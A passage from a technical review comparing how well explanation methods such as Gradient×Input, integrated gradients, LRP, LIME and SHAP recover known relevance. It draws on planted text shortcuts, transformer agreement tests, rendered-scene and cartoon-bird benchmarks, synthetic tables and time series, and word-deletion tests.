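| Gradient×Input | 100 | 35–92 | 29–59 | 31–58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99–100 | 67–95 | 29–59 | 31–58 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 100 | 71–87 | 69–99 | 47–71 |
| LIME | 100 | 66–85 | 98–100 | 59–88 |

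Gradient, which did badly in Poerner and colleagues' tests, was clearly the best method for BERT. On the LSTM, its precision for two tokens was close to 50%, the score for finding one token and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. They did not test this explanation.

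The test also suits Gradient better than the arithmetic tasks did, because a method passes if it ranks the planted tokens first, even if it gets the sign or amount of relevance wrong.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Gradient produces one slope for each number in a token's embedding, and the user must reduce these slopes to one score. Taking the length of the vector they form gave nearly perfect results on BERT, but taking their average, in which positive and negative slopes can cancel, gave a precision of only 34% to 46%.

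For integrated gradients on BERT, a zero baseline gave the same precision as Gradient×Input. A baseline of mask tokens, which hide words during BERT's training, raised the precision for a single token in long film reviews from 59% to 99%. Computing the path in 1,000 steps instead of 100 hardly helped. LIME, by contrast, usually did better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, appears in the data when BERT is trained on the classification task. If so, LIME's altered texts are less out-of-distribution when they use the unknown-word token.

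Gradient×Input always found a single token on the LSTM, but on long film reviews its precision fell to 35% when the token mattered only if another was present. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a method that performs well in one setting may not do so with another model or a more complex shortcut. An engineer should therefore plant a cue like the one she suspects in her own data, train her own type of network on it, and repeat the comparison rather than rely on the winner in their table. She should also train several copies, because Bastings and colleagues report results from only one trained network in each setting.

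### The same tests on transformers

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) turned hybrid documents into a more uniform test, the Sequence Pointing Game. They cut segments from different classes to the same length, joined them in random order, and measured what share of a method's positive relevance for each class fell in the right segment. The test avoids the uneven chance level of the Yelp test. Attention weights, which are the same for every class, score exactly 50%.

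On ordinary BERT classifiers for news, film reviews and hate speech, Gradient×Input scored 45% to 49%, slightly worse than attention. LIME scored 80% on news but only 58% to 60% on the other two. A sampling version of the Shapley value reached 83% on news, 71% on reviews and 67% on hate speech. Wang and colleagues used only texts that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence, so the methods may do worse on borderline cases.

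*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* also applies the agreement test to transformers, comparing five methods on about 29,000 sentences. Each method explains the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. This is more precise than explaining the score for "are" alone, since a word can make both "is" and "are" more likely.

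The comparison includes ALTI-Logit and two versions of LRP. ALTI-Logit splits the final output into contributions from each layer. It traces the contributions of the attention blocks back to individual input words, but not those of the other blocks. The table shows how often, in percent, the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens for two sizes of each model.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
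|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP, which divides relevance equally at products, did far better than the other methods on Llama but worse than the older LRP on GPT-2. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ between the two model families, whose components are mostly similar.

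Gradient×Input was perfect on addition but close to random choice on GPT-2. This result and the method's poor results on BERT in the shortcut test and the Sequence Pointing Game are good evidence against using it unmodified on transformers.

An error in an older benchmark shows how much a method's score can depend on the expected answers. The benchmark's designers had treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one. In "When the rain stops, the roads are", that would be "rain", although the verb agrees with "roads". On the small GPT-2, ALTI-Logit had scored about 0.60 on a measure that gives 1 if the subject ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. With corrected labels, it scored 0.81. The new labels still rely on a parser that makes occasional mistakes.

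A badly chosen measure can also distort the results. One of the four measures in the comparison expects positive relevance for the subject and zero or negative relevance for every other token. By this measure, random scores are right half the time, while AttnLRP is right for only 33% to 41% of tokens, even on Llama, where it often finds the subject. But other words, such as "few", can reasonably support the verb form too, so a positive score outside the subject is not necessarily an error.

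### Which part of the prompt produced the answer

People often give a language model several examples or documents and want to know which one led to its answer. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts built so that one example settles the rule. In one task, the model sees "aa" become "aaaa" and "hh" become "hhhh". The rule could be to double the letters or to add two. A third example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", rules out doubling, so "i" should become "iii". An explanation method passes the test if it gives this third example the highest score, or one of the two highest.

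Ye and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families on five such tasks and a simple memory task. They trained the models on each task and kept only correct answers, to make sure the models could use the decisive example. Removing one example at a time worked best overall. They note that this is unsurprising, because the task was designed to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the other methods, the plain gradient often beat integrated gradients and attention weights. But no method worked reliably across tasks and models, and some frequently failed even when the model only had to look up a value in the prompt. The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models.

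Their tasks avoid the problem that, with real documents, the model may already know the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from a collection on which they further trained the model and three from a collection they held out. They applied four methods designed to score passages to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models before and after the training.

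The ranking of the passages changed considerably once the model had learned some of them. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the answer tended to fall after training. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages the model had learned. At best, 52% of the guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

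Whether the methods are unfaithful, as has been claimed, depends on the question. If a model answers correctly with or without a passage, a low score correctly indicates that removing the passage makes no difference. It misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer. The guessing test is also harsh, because the methods were not designed to identify where a model's knowledge came from. The expected answers are less certain than they look, because the models' original training data is not public and may have included some of the supposedly new passages.

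One passage can also substitute for another. On the largest model, the top passage chosen by one method, TracLLM, recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from all six passages. Removing that passage reduced the gain by only 25%, since the others contained much of the same information. Testing only by removal would therefore underrate this choice, while testing only the top passage by itself would not reveal the redundancy.

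### Tests of internal parts

Hybrid documents, agreement, planted shortcuts and the prompt tests all check input relevance, meaning which words or passages mattered. Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead ask which internal parts of a network carry out a task. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), for example, uses subject-verb agreement to look for a circuit, a set of internal parts that together produce the right verb form.

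These researchers also need known answers, and some build transformers whose internal algorithm they know. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, translates a short program into transformer weights, so its users know which part of the transformer performs each step. Compiled weights may be as atypical as those of Hao's hand-built LSTMs. InterpBench, from 2024, therefore contains transformers trained to follow a chosen algorithm internally. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, tests whether methods can find circuits and locate the intermediate quantities a model computes.

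A method can pass such a test without scoring the input words correctly. Knowing the algorithm helps to derive the correct scores, but one still has to choose a baseline, for example when the algorithm subtracts one number from another. Conversely, a method that finds the subject of a sentence may not show which part of the network connects it to the verb.

Some methods for scoring inputs can also score a network's internal parts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP and other methods to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. It tests the methods on 100 minimal pairs, which are texts that differ by a known edit. Under SHAP, an edited feature outranked a randomly chosen one about 79% of the time for insertions, but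 only 51% to 52% of the time for removals. Guessing would give 50%. The test is imperfect, because the measured output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals. This cannot explain the worse result for removals, since the output moved as expected more often for them than for insertions.

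## Tests in images, tables and time series with known relevance

When a computer program draws an image, it can record which object each pixel belongs to. Researchers test explanation methods on such images because nobody can list the pixels that a network should use to classify a photograph. They have built similar tests for tables and time series by generating the data from formulas.

### Questions about rendered scenes

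*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) starts from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 answers.

The question determines which object matters, so two questions about the same scene should have different relevance maps. A method that always highlights the middle of the image would fail on this test, though it does well on ordinary photographs because the object is often in the middle.

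The test has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex questions, which may involve comparing, counting or locating several objects. For each question, the program produces masks that mark the relevant pixels. A simple question has one mask for the target object and another for all objects in the scene.

For complex questions, it is less clear which objects are relevant. Suppose the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube. The narrowest mask contains only the cube. A wider one adds the objects to its left. The next adds any other objects considered in working out the answer, such as other grey objects. The widest again covers all objects.

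The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored explanations only for correct answers. They didn't alter the images, so the test itself creates no out-of-distribution inputs.

### Relevance mass and relevance rank

Let $M$ be the set of pixels in the mask and $K$ their number. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask:

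$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

For relevance rank accuracy, one takes the $K$ pixels with the highest relevance, $T_K$, and calculates what share of them is in the mask:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap M|}{K}$$

Here is an invented image of eight pixels, three of which belong to the target object:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
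| In the mask | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Relevance | 60 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The object receives 80 of the 100 units of relevance, so mass accuracy is 0.80. The three highest scores are 60, 15 and 12, two of which are in the mask, so rank accuracy is 0.67. If pixel 8 had a relevance of 100 instead of 0, mass accuracy would fall to 0.40, but rank accuracy would still be 0.67.

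A method can reach a mass accuracy of 1 by highlighting only the edge of the object. Rank accuracy reaches 1 only if the highest-scored pixels fill the whole mask, so a method gets a lower score if it correctly shows that the network used only the edge. Neither measure tests the signs of the scores, because Arras and colleagues first combined each pixel's three colour scores into a single positive number.

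### How the ranking depends on the mask

Arras and colleagues count ten methods, although their results have eleven rows. Excitation Backprop is LRP with the same rule in every layer. Grad-CAM uses feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image the network detected a pattern. It weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average slopes, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map. Deconvnet, like Guided Backprop, drops negative values while passing slopes backwards. VarGrad is like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the slopes over noisy copies instead of the average.

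The table shows the average results for simple questions.

| Method | Mass, target object | Mass, all objects | Rank, target object | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
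| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

With the target mask, LRP is well ahead of integrated gradients on mass accuracy, but with the mask for all objects it is slightly behind. Both methods assign very little relevance to the background, but integrated gradients assign 26% of the relevance to objects the question didn't ask about, compared with 11% for LRP. On complex questions, LRP's lead shrinks from 0.15 with the narrowest mask to 0.04 with the third, and with the widest mask LRP is 0.01 behind. Grad-CAM rises from last to sixth on rank accuracy when the mask covers all objects.

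The 26% may not be an error, because the network was designed to compare pairs of positions in the image and may well use other objects to identify the cyan sphere. Arras and colleagues defend the target mask with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, and they conclude that the network relies mainly on the target. This argument is partly circular, because they infer which parts of the image the network uses from the methods they are testing. They also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which could help the network recognize shapes.

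LRP's first place also calls for some caution, because Samek had helped to develop LRP, and the researchers tuned every method on the test itself and reported only the best variant. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the black one that Sundararajan and colleagues had used. Users can't tune a method this way because they have no masks.

The best LRP variant was also not the epsilon rule, which did very poorly on this network. In its hidden layers it used a rule that counts only positive contributions:

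$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+ + b_j^+}\,R_j$$

The plus sign means negative values become zero. For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, a bias of 1 and a relevance of 3, this rule gives the first input $\frac{3}{4}\times 3 = 2.25$ and the second input zero. The subtraction task requires showing that an input counted against the answer, which this rule can never do. So the LRP that did best here is a different method from the LRP that passed the arithmetic tests.

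### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) asked how a network reacts when part of an object disappears. They built cartoon birds from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. The network had to name the species from images with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

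Removing a wing from a photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the network's training data. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from half of their 50,000 training images. They counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as equally correct. A bird without wings was therefore a familiar input with a defined answer, unlike the arithmetic sequence with one number blanked out.

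Their single deletion test removes one part at a time and records how far the score for the species falls. It then compares the order of these drops with the order of the relevance scores, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$:

$$\text{SD} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\bar\rho$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average over all test images. A value of 0.5 means that the two orders are unrelated. Suppose the drops are 5 for the beak, 4 for the wings, 3 for the tail, 1 for the eyes and 0 for the feet, and a method ranks the wings first, then the tail, beak, eyes and feet. The correlation is 0.7 and the bird's score is 0.85.

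The overall score averages this result with two others, completeness and contrastivity. Completeness includes whether the prediction stays the same when only the parts marked as important remain, and whether it changes when those parts are removed. Contrastivity measures whether the map shifts to the right parts when the method explains a different species. The table shows four methods on two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT). RISE hides random areas of the image and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

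| Method | SD, VGG16 | SD, ResNet-50 | SD, ViT | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Gradient×Input's ranking was almost unrelated to the actual drops. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, and none scored above 0.79 on single deletion. They conclude that current methods find the important areas fairly well but do not reliably show how important each one is.

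LIME's overall score of 0.29 or 0.30 is misleadingly low. Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no map and entered zeros for two of the score's three parts, which are undefined for such a map. On the third part, completeness, LIME scored 0.86 to 0.91, about as good as integrated gradients.

Grad-CAM had the highest overall score on VGG16, although it was the worst method on CLEVR-XAI. Part of the reason may be that single deletion adds up the relevance within each body part and ignores the background, so blurring lowers a map's score less than it would in a comparison with a pixel mask. The networks also differ. Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor result to its averaging of slopes over the whole image, which may do more harm when the question singles out one of several objects.

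### Ground truth from the scene or from the network

CLEVR-XAI takes its expected answer from the scene and the question, while single deletion takes it from the trained network's response to a change. The two answers can differ even when the network makes no errors.

Suppose a network recognizes a species by its tail alone. If the test used a mask of the whole bird, relevance on the beak would count as correct, even though the beak doesn't affect the network's output. Removing parts one at a time would show that only the tail matters. Now suppose the network could recognize the species from either the beak or the tail. Removing parts one at a time would then give both a low score, as with the two a's in "aacb", while the mask would still include both.

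Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one part at a time treats each part as if it acted alone, which may not be true of the real network. One of their completeness checks avoids this problem by using the scene to list every set of parts that is enough to identify the species. An explanation passes if it highlights any one of these sets. The check assumes the network has learned the species correctly, so they leave out misclassified birds.

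Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, object that CLEVR-XAI checks where relevance falls but not how much each object should receive. They drew images of circles, squares and crosses and calculated each label from the number of shapes of each kind, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. They argue that these weights are the correct relevance if a network learns the formula. To check this, they compared the weights with LIME's explanations, and they justified trusting LIME partly by its more than 5,000 citations. This is weak support for a dataset meant to test methods such as LIME.

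### Silhouettes and time series

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the intervention approach to three new kinds of data and tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind. They first turned the cartoon birds into black-and-white silhouettes. The expected relevance of each part is the change in the network's output when that part is removed.

Their main measure, similarity, is the overlap between the method's scores $e_j$ and the expected scores $g_j$, with both sets scaled to sum to 1:

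$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

A second measure, AUC, is roughly the chance that a relevant pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a random map.

| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
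| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME is the worst method on similarity and the best on AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions instead of pixels, and that the program used to divide the image into regions had already separated the bird from the background. The methods therefore gave the background little relevance, which raises AUC. A map that coloured the whole bird evenly would also have a high AUC, but it would not show whether the wings or the tail mattered.

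The similarity scores are also hard to interpret because they varied widely across images. The top three methods had an average score of 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Since scores range from 0 to 1, at least two thirds of the images scored either below 0.2 or above 0.8. Few explanations therefore scored close to the average, and the differences among the top three methods are negligible.

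For time series, the researchers traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a central point, which gave up to 1,251 steps per bird. To find the relevance of a wing, they removed it from the image and traced the outline again, using the same centre to keep the two series comparable. However, removing a wing can also change the length of the outline, which shifts every later step.

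The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter here, because they measure what the classifier does and not what it should do. A score this low would be a serious problem for scene-based ground truth.

RISE had the highest similarity, 0.522, followed by LIME with 0.442. KernelSHAP scored 0.007. The researchers suspect that KernelSHAP failed because it treated every time step as a separate feature, and that their small background dataset may have made this worse. If the expected relevance were spread evenly over 1,251 steps, a method that assigned all relevance to nine isolated steps would score about 0.007. T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, scored 0.386 and 0.424 in its two variants. The result is a reason for caution about using KernelSHAP on single time steps, but only weak evidence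 against Shapley values in general.

### A table test that rewards the gradient

For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The network learned whether the following sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

Gradient, the simplest method, appears to have done best, with a similarity of 0.980. LORE, which builds simple rules around the input, came second with 0.784, followed by integrated gradients (0.642), DeepLIFT (0.636), KernelSHAP (0.601) and LIME (0.560).

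But the expected relevance of a column is the change in output when its value falls by a single step:

$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor of 0.01 is the same for every column, so it disappears when the scores are scaled. The result is almost exactly the slope, which Gradient computes. A test can favour a method that computes the same quantity the test uses as its expected answer.

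An invented example shows the effect on the other methods. The network outputs the sum itself, and the row has values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The table gives each column's share of the relevance when its value falls by one step and when it falls to zero.

| Column | Value | Share, one step lower | Share, lowered to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| $x_3$ | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

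The first column contributes most of the sum, but its sine curve is already flattening, so a small change in the second column has more effect. A method that correctly measured every contribution from zero would have a similarity of 0.33 + 0.22 + 0.06 = 0.61. This is close to the results for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, all of which used zero as their baseline. This invented row shows that a method can score near 0.6 without being wrong, though one row doesn't prove that these methods were right.

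The researchers consider it an advantage that their test needs no external baseline, but the value one step lower effectively serves as the baseline. Since the training data includes zeros, they could have lowered each column to zero without creating an unfamiliar input, which would have made the comparison fairer to methods that use a zero baseline.

### Tables with columns of pure noise

Katakam took the expected scores from the formula that generated the data. Each of his three tasks has 20 columns and three classes. The label is the class with the highest score after random error is added. In the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of five columns. In the sparse task, the class scores are formulas such as $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$. In the interaction task, they contain products, as in $x_0x_1+x_2$. The remaining 14 or 15 columns are noise.

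The expected relevance is the slope of the true class score multiplied by the input, where the linear task measures each input from its average. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, has a similar form:

$$e_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\,(\mathbf{g} M_K)_j, \qquad M = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{g}_i^{\top}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ holds the network's slopes at the input, and $M$ summarizes its slopes over the training data. $M_K$ keeps only the directions in which these slopes are typically large. The method is Gradient×Input with a filter that suppresses unusual slopes.

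The table shows the average rank correlation with the expected scores and the share of relevance that falls on columns with no expected relevance.

| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: noise | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: noise | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
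| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

AGOP-IxG performs best on all three tasks. LIME almost matches it on the linear task, which suits LIME's linear model, but falls well behind on the other two. AGOP-IxG also took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

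The correlations are better than they look. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 expected scores are tied at zero, so a method that ranks the five useful columns perfectly but gives the noise columns small, unequal scores can reach only 0.76. A correlation of 0.707 is close to that limit.

A more serious doubt is whether the noise share measures errors in the explanations or the network's own use of the noise columns. If the network had learned the linear class scores exactly, Gradient×Input would have reproduced the expected relevance almost exactly. Instead, it put 30% of the relevance on noise columns, so the network's slopes must differ from those of the formula. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network classified all the training data correctly but only about 85% of the test data. It had evidently memorized random errors in the training labels, and it may have used the noise columns to do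 so.

If the network responds to a noise column, a faithful explanation should show this. AGOP-IxG may do well because it filters out such responses, which would make its explanations match the formula better but the network less well. Katakam excludes misclassified rows because the network may have used other columns there, but it may also have done so in rows it classified correctly. He could have checked this by changing only the noise columns and measuring how much the class scores moved.

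### Shapes for testing the measures themselves

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used artificial images mainly to test measures of explanation quality. Class activation maps (CAMs) are built from a network's internal layers, as in Grad-CAM.

Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The six kinds of shape varied in colour, size, angle and position, and all had the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers applied ten explanation methods and compared each map with the true mask of the shape by cosine similarity. They also checked which quality measures, calculated without the mask, correlated with this similarity.

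Average Drop, a widely used measure, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map that marks every pixel as fully relevant leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. The researchers' own measure, ARCC, had the highest correlation with the true masks. It combines a deletion test called ROAD with checks of whether the map highlights too much and whether it stays similar when recomputed on the highlighted area. On FunnyBirds, ARCC was no better than ROAD alone.

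ARCC depends on the size of the scores, while ROAD uses only their order. In one example, Domeniconi and colleagues raised every score in a map to the power of one eighth, which made weak areas look almost as strong as the main one. ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

Cosine similarity is higher for maps that fill the whole shape. Suppose a triangle covers 100 pixels and the network recognizes it from 10 pixels at one corner. A map that assigns equal relevance to those 10 pixels and none to the others has a cosine similarity of 0.32, although its relevance mass accuracy is 1. A quality measure that agrees with cosine similarity may therefore score a map of the whole shape above a faithful explanation.

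### What artificial data leaves out

More realistic images do not necessarily change the results. Hesse and colleagues also tried photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts. They found that their measurements stayed largely the same because the networks learned to ignore these additions.

In real photographs, the background often helps to predict the class. Arras and colleagues mention image classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, or that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. CLEVR-XAI and the *Where's Waldo?* shapes exclude such clues so that the correct mask is known, but this means they can't show whether a method would reveal that a network relies on grass to recognize cows. Planted shortcuts test this more directly. Even a background that gives no clue to the class may deserve some relevance, for example if the network uses it to cancel noise.

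The tests also favour evidence with clear boundaries, such as a wing or a sphere, which a program can remove. A disease that slightly changes the texture of a whole lung has no separate part to remove, and nobody knows how well results for birds apply to it.

The columns in the three-column table test vary independently, but in a bank's records, people with high debt payments also tend to miss payments. The test therefore cannot show which of SHAP's ways of replacing an absent value would mislead a user when columns are correlated.

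Katakam's results suggest that the method that does best on artificial tables may not do best on real data. When he tested the same five methods by removing columns and retraining the network, AGOP-IxG came last on income data and third on credit card data. The differences between methods were very small, and he points out that this test measures the quality of a ranking averaged over many people, whereas his artificial tasks measure the quality of the explanation for each case.

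## Tests on real data without known relevance

Researchers can run a deletion test on ordinary data without knowing the correct relevance scores. If the network relied on the words that a method ranks highest, deleting them should lower the network's accuracy faster than deleting words at random. Researchers have used the test on images and tables as well as text.

### Deleting words from film reviews

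Arras and colleagues ran the test on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words.

For sentences the network had classified correctly, the test deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class first. Accuracy on these sentences starts at 100% and should fall. For sentences the network had misclassified, the test deleted the words with the lowest relevance first, to remove those that counted against the true class. Accuracy on these sentences starts at zero and should rise.

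They reported each change in accuracy, $\Delta$, on a scale where deleting random words scores 0 and following occlusion scores 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{method}}-\Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}}-\Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Random deletion scores 0 on this scale and occlusion scores 100. If random deletion lowers accuracy by 10 points, occlusion by 50 and another method by 40, the other method scores 75. Occlusion here measures how far the probability of the class falls when a word is blanked out. A second version measures the fall in the class score, before the network converts scores to probabilities.

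| Method | Correct sentences, highest relevance first | Misclassified sentences, lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (class score) | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations in the first column reach almost 16 points, so the order of the top four methods means little. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words and got similar results.

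Gradient does worse than chance on misclassified sentences because its scores are squared slopes, which are never negative. Its lowest scores therefore go to words such as "the", and deleting those words has less effect than deleting random ones.

The gap between the two versions of occlusion in the second column is more surprising. Suppose the true class has a score of 2 and a rival class wins with 3. Deleting one word leaves the true class at 2 but lowers the rival to 1, which corrects the mistake. The version based on class scores gives this word a relevance of zero, since the true class's score has not changed. With only these two classes, the probability of the true class rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so the version based on probabilities gives the word a relevance of −0.46, and it is deleted early. LRP, CD and the gradient methods also explained only the score of the true class. Their low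 results on misclassified sentences may therefore be due more to the quantity they explained than to how well they explained it. Explaining the difference between two class scores, as in the agreement test on transformers, would be a fairer comparison.

### Why CD and Gradient×Input change places

CD failed the subtraction test but scores 92 here, while Gradient×Input passed subtraction and scores only 66. These results are compatible because the tests check different things. According to the chapter by Arras and colleagues, deletion tests check the sign and order of the scores, and arithmetic tests check their size.

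The deletion test is easier for CD because a method can get the size of every relevance score wrong and still do well if it ranks the two or three decisive words first. Film reviews may also resemble addition more than subtraction, because a word like "dull" counts against a film almost wherever it appears, whereas order matters in subtraction. If few sentences depend on phrases like "not good", CD could mishandle them and lose few points. Repeating the deletion test on only the sentences that contain a negation would show whether CD mishandles negation.

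Gradient×Input has the opposite problem. It is exact for a linear task such as subtraction, but a sentiment classifier is not linear. Suppose, as an invented example, that the output is $\tanh(x_1)+\tanh(x_2)$ and each input stands for one word:

| Word | Input | Slope | Gradient×Input | Fall in output when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| "decent" | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

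Deleting "superb" has about twice the effect of deleting "decent", but Gradient×Input ranks "decent" first because the curve has flattened at 3. The arithmetic tasks couldn't reveal this weakness.

The deletion result is the better guide to which words would change the decision, while the arithmetic result is the better guide to how much each word contributed. Only LRP-all did well on both, though the reservations about larger memories and lost gate information apply to its arithmetic scores.

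### Why deletion favours occlusion

Occlusion computes relevance in almost the same way as the deletion test checks it, by taking out words and recording the effect. Arras and colleagues chose occlusion as the top of their scale for exactly this reason, so its score of 100 is not a finding. (They deleted words outright instead of blanking them, but say that blanking gave similar results.)

Occlusion underrates words that can substitute for each other, so a better method is possible even by this standard. If a review contains "superb" twice, a method that ranked both occurrences first could change the class with two deletions and score above 100.

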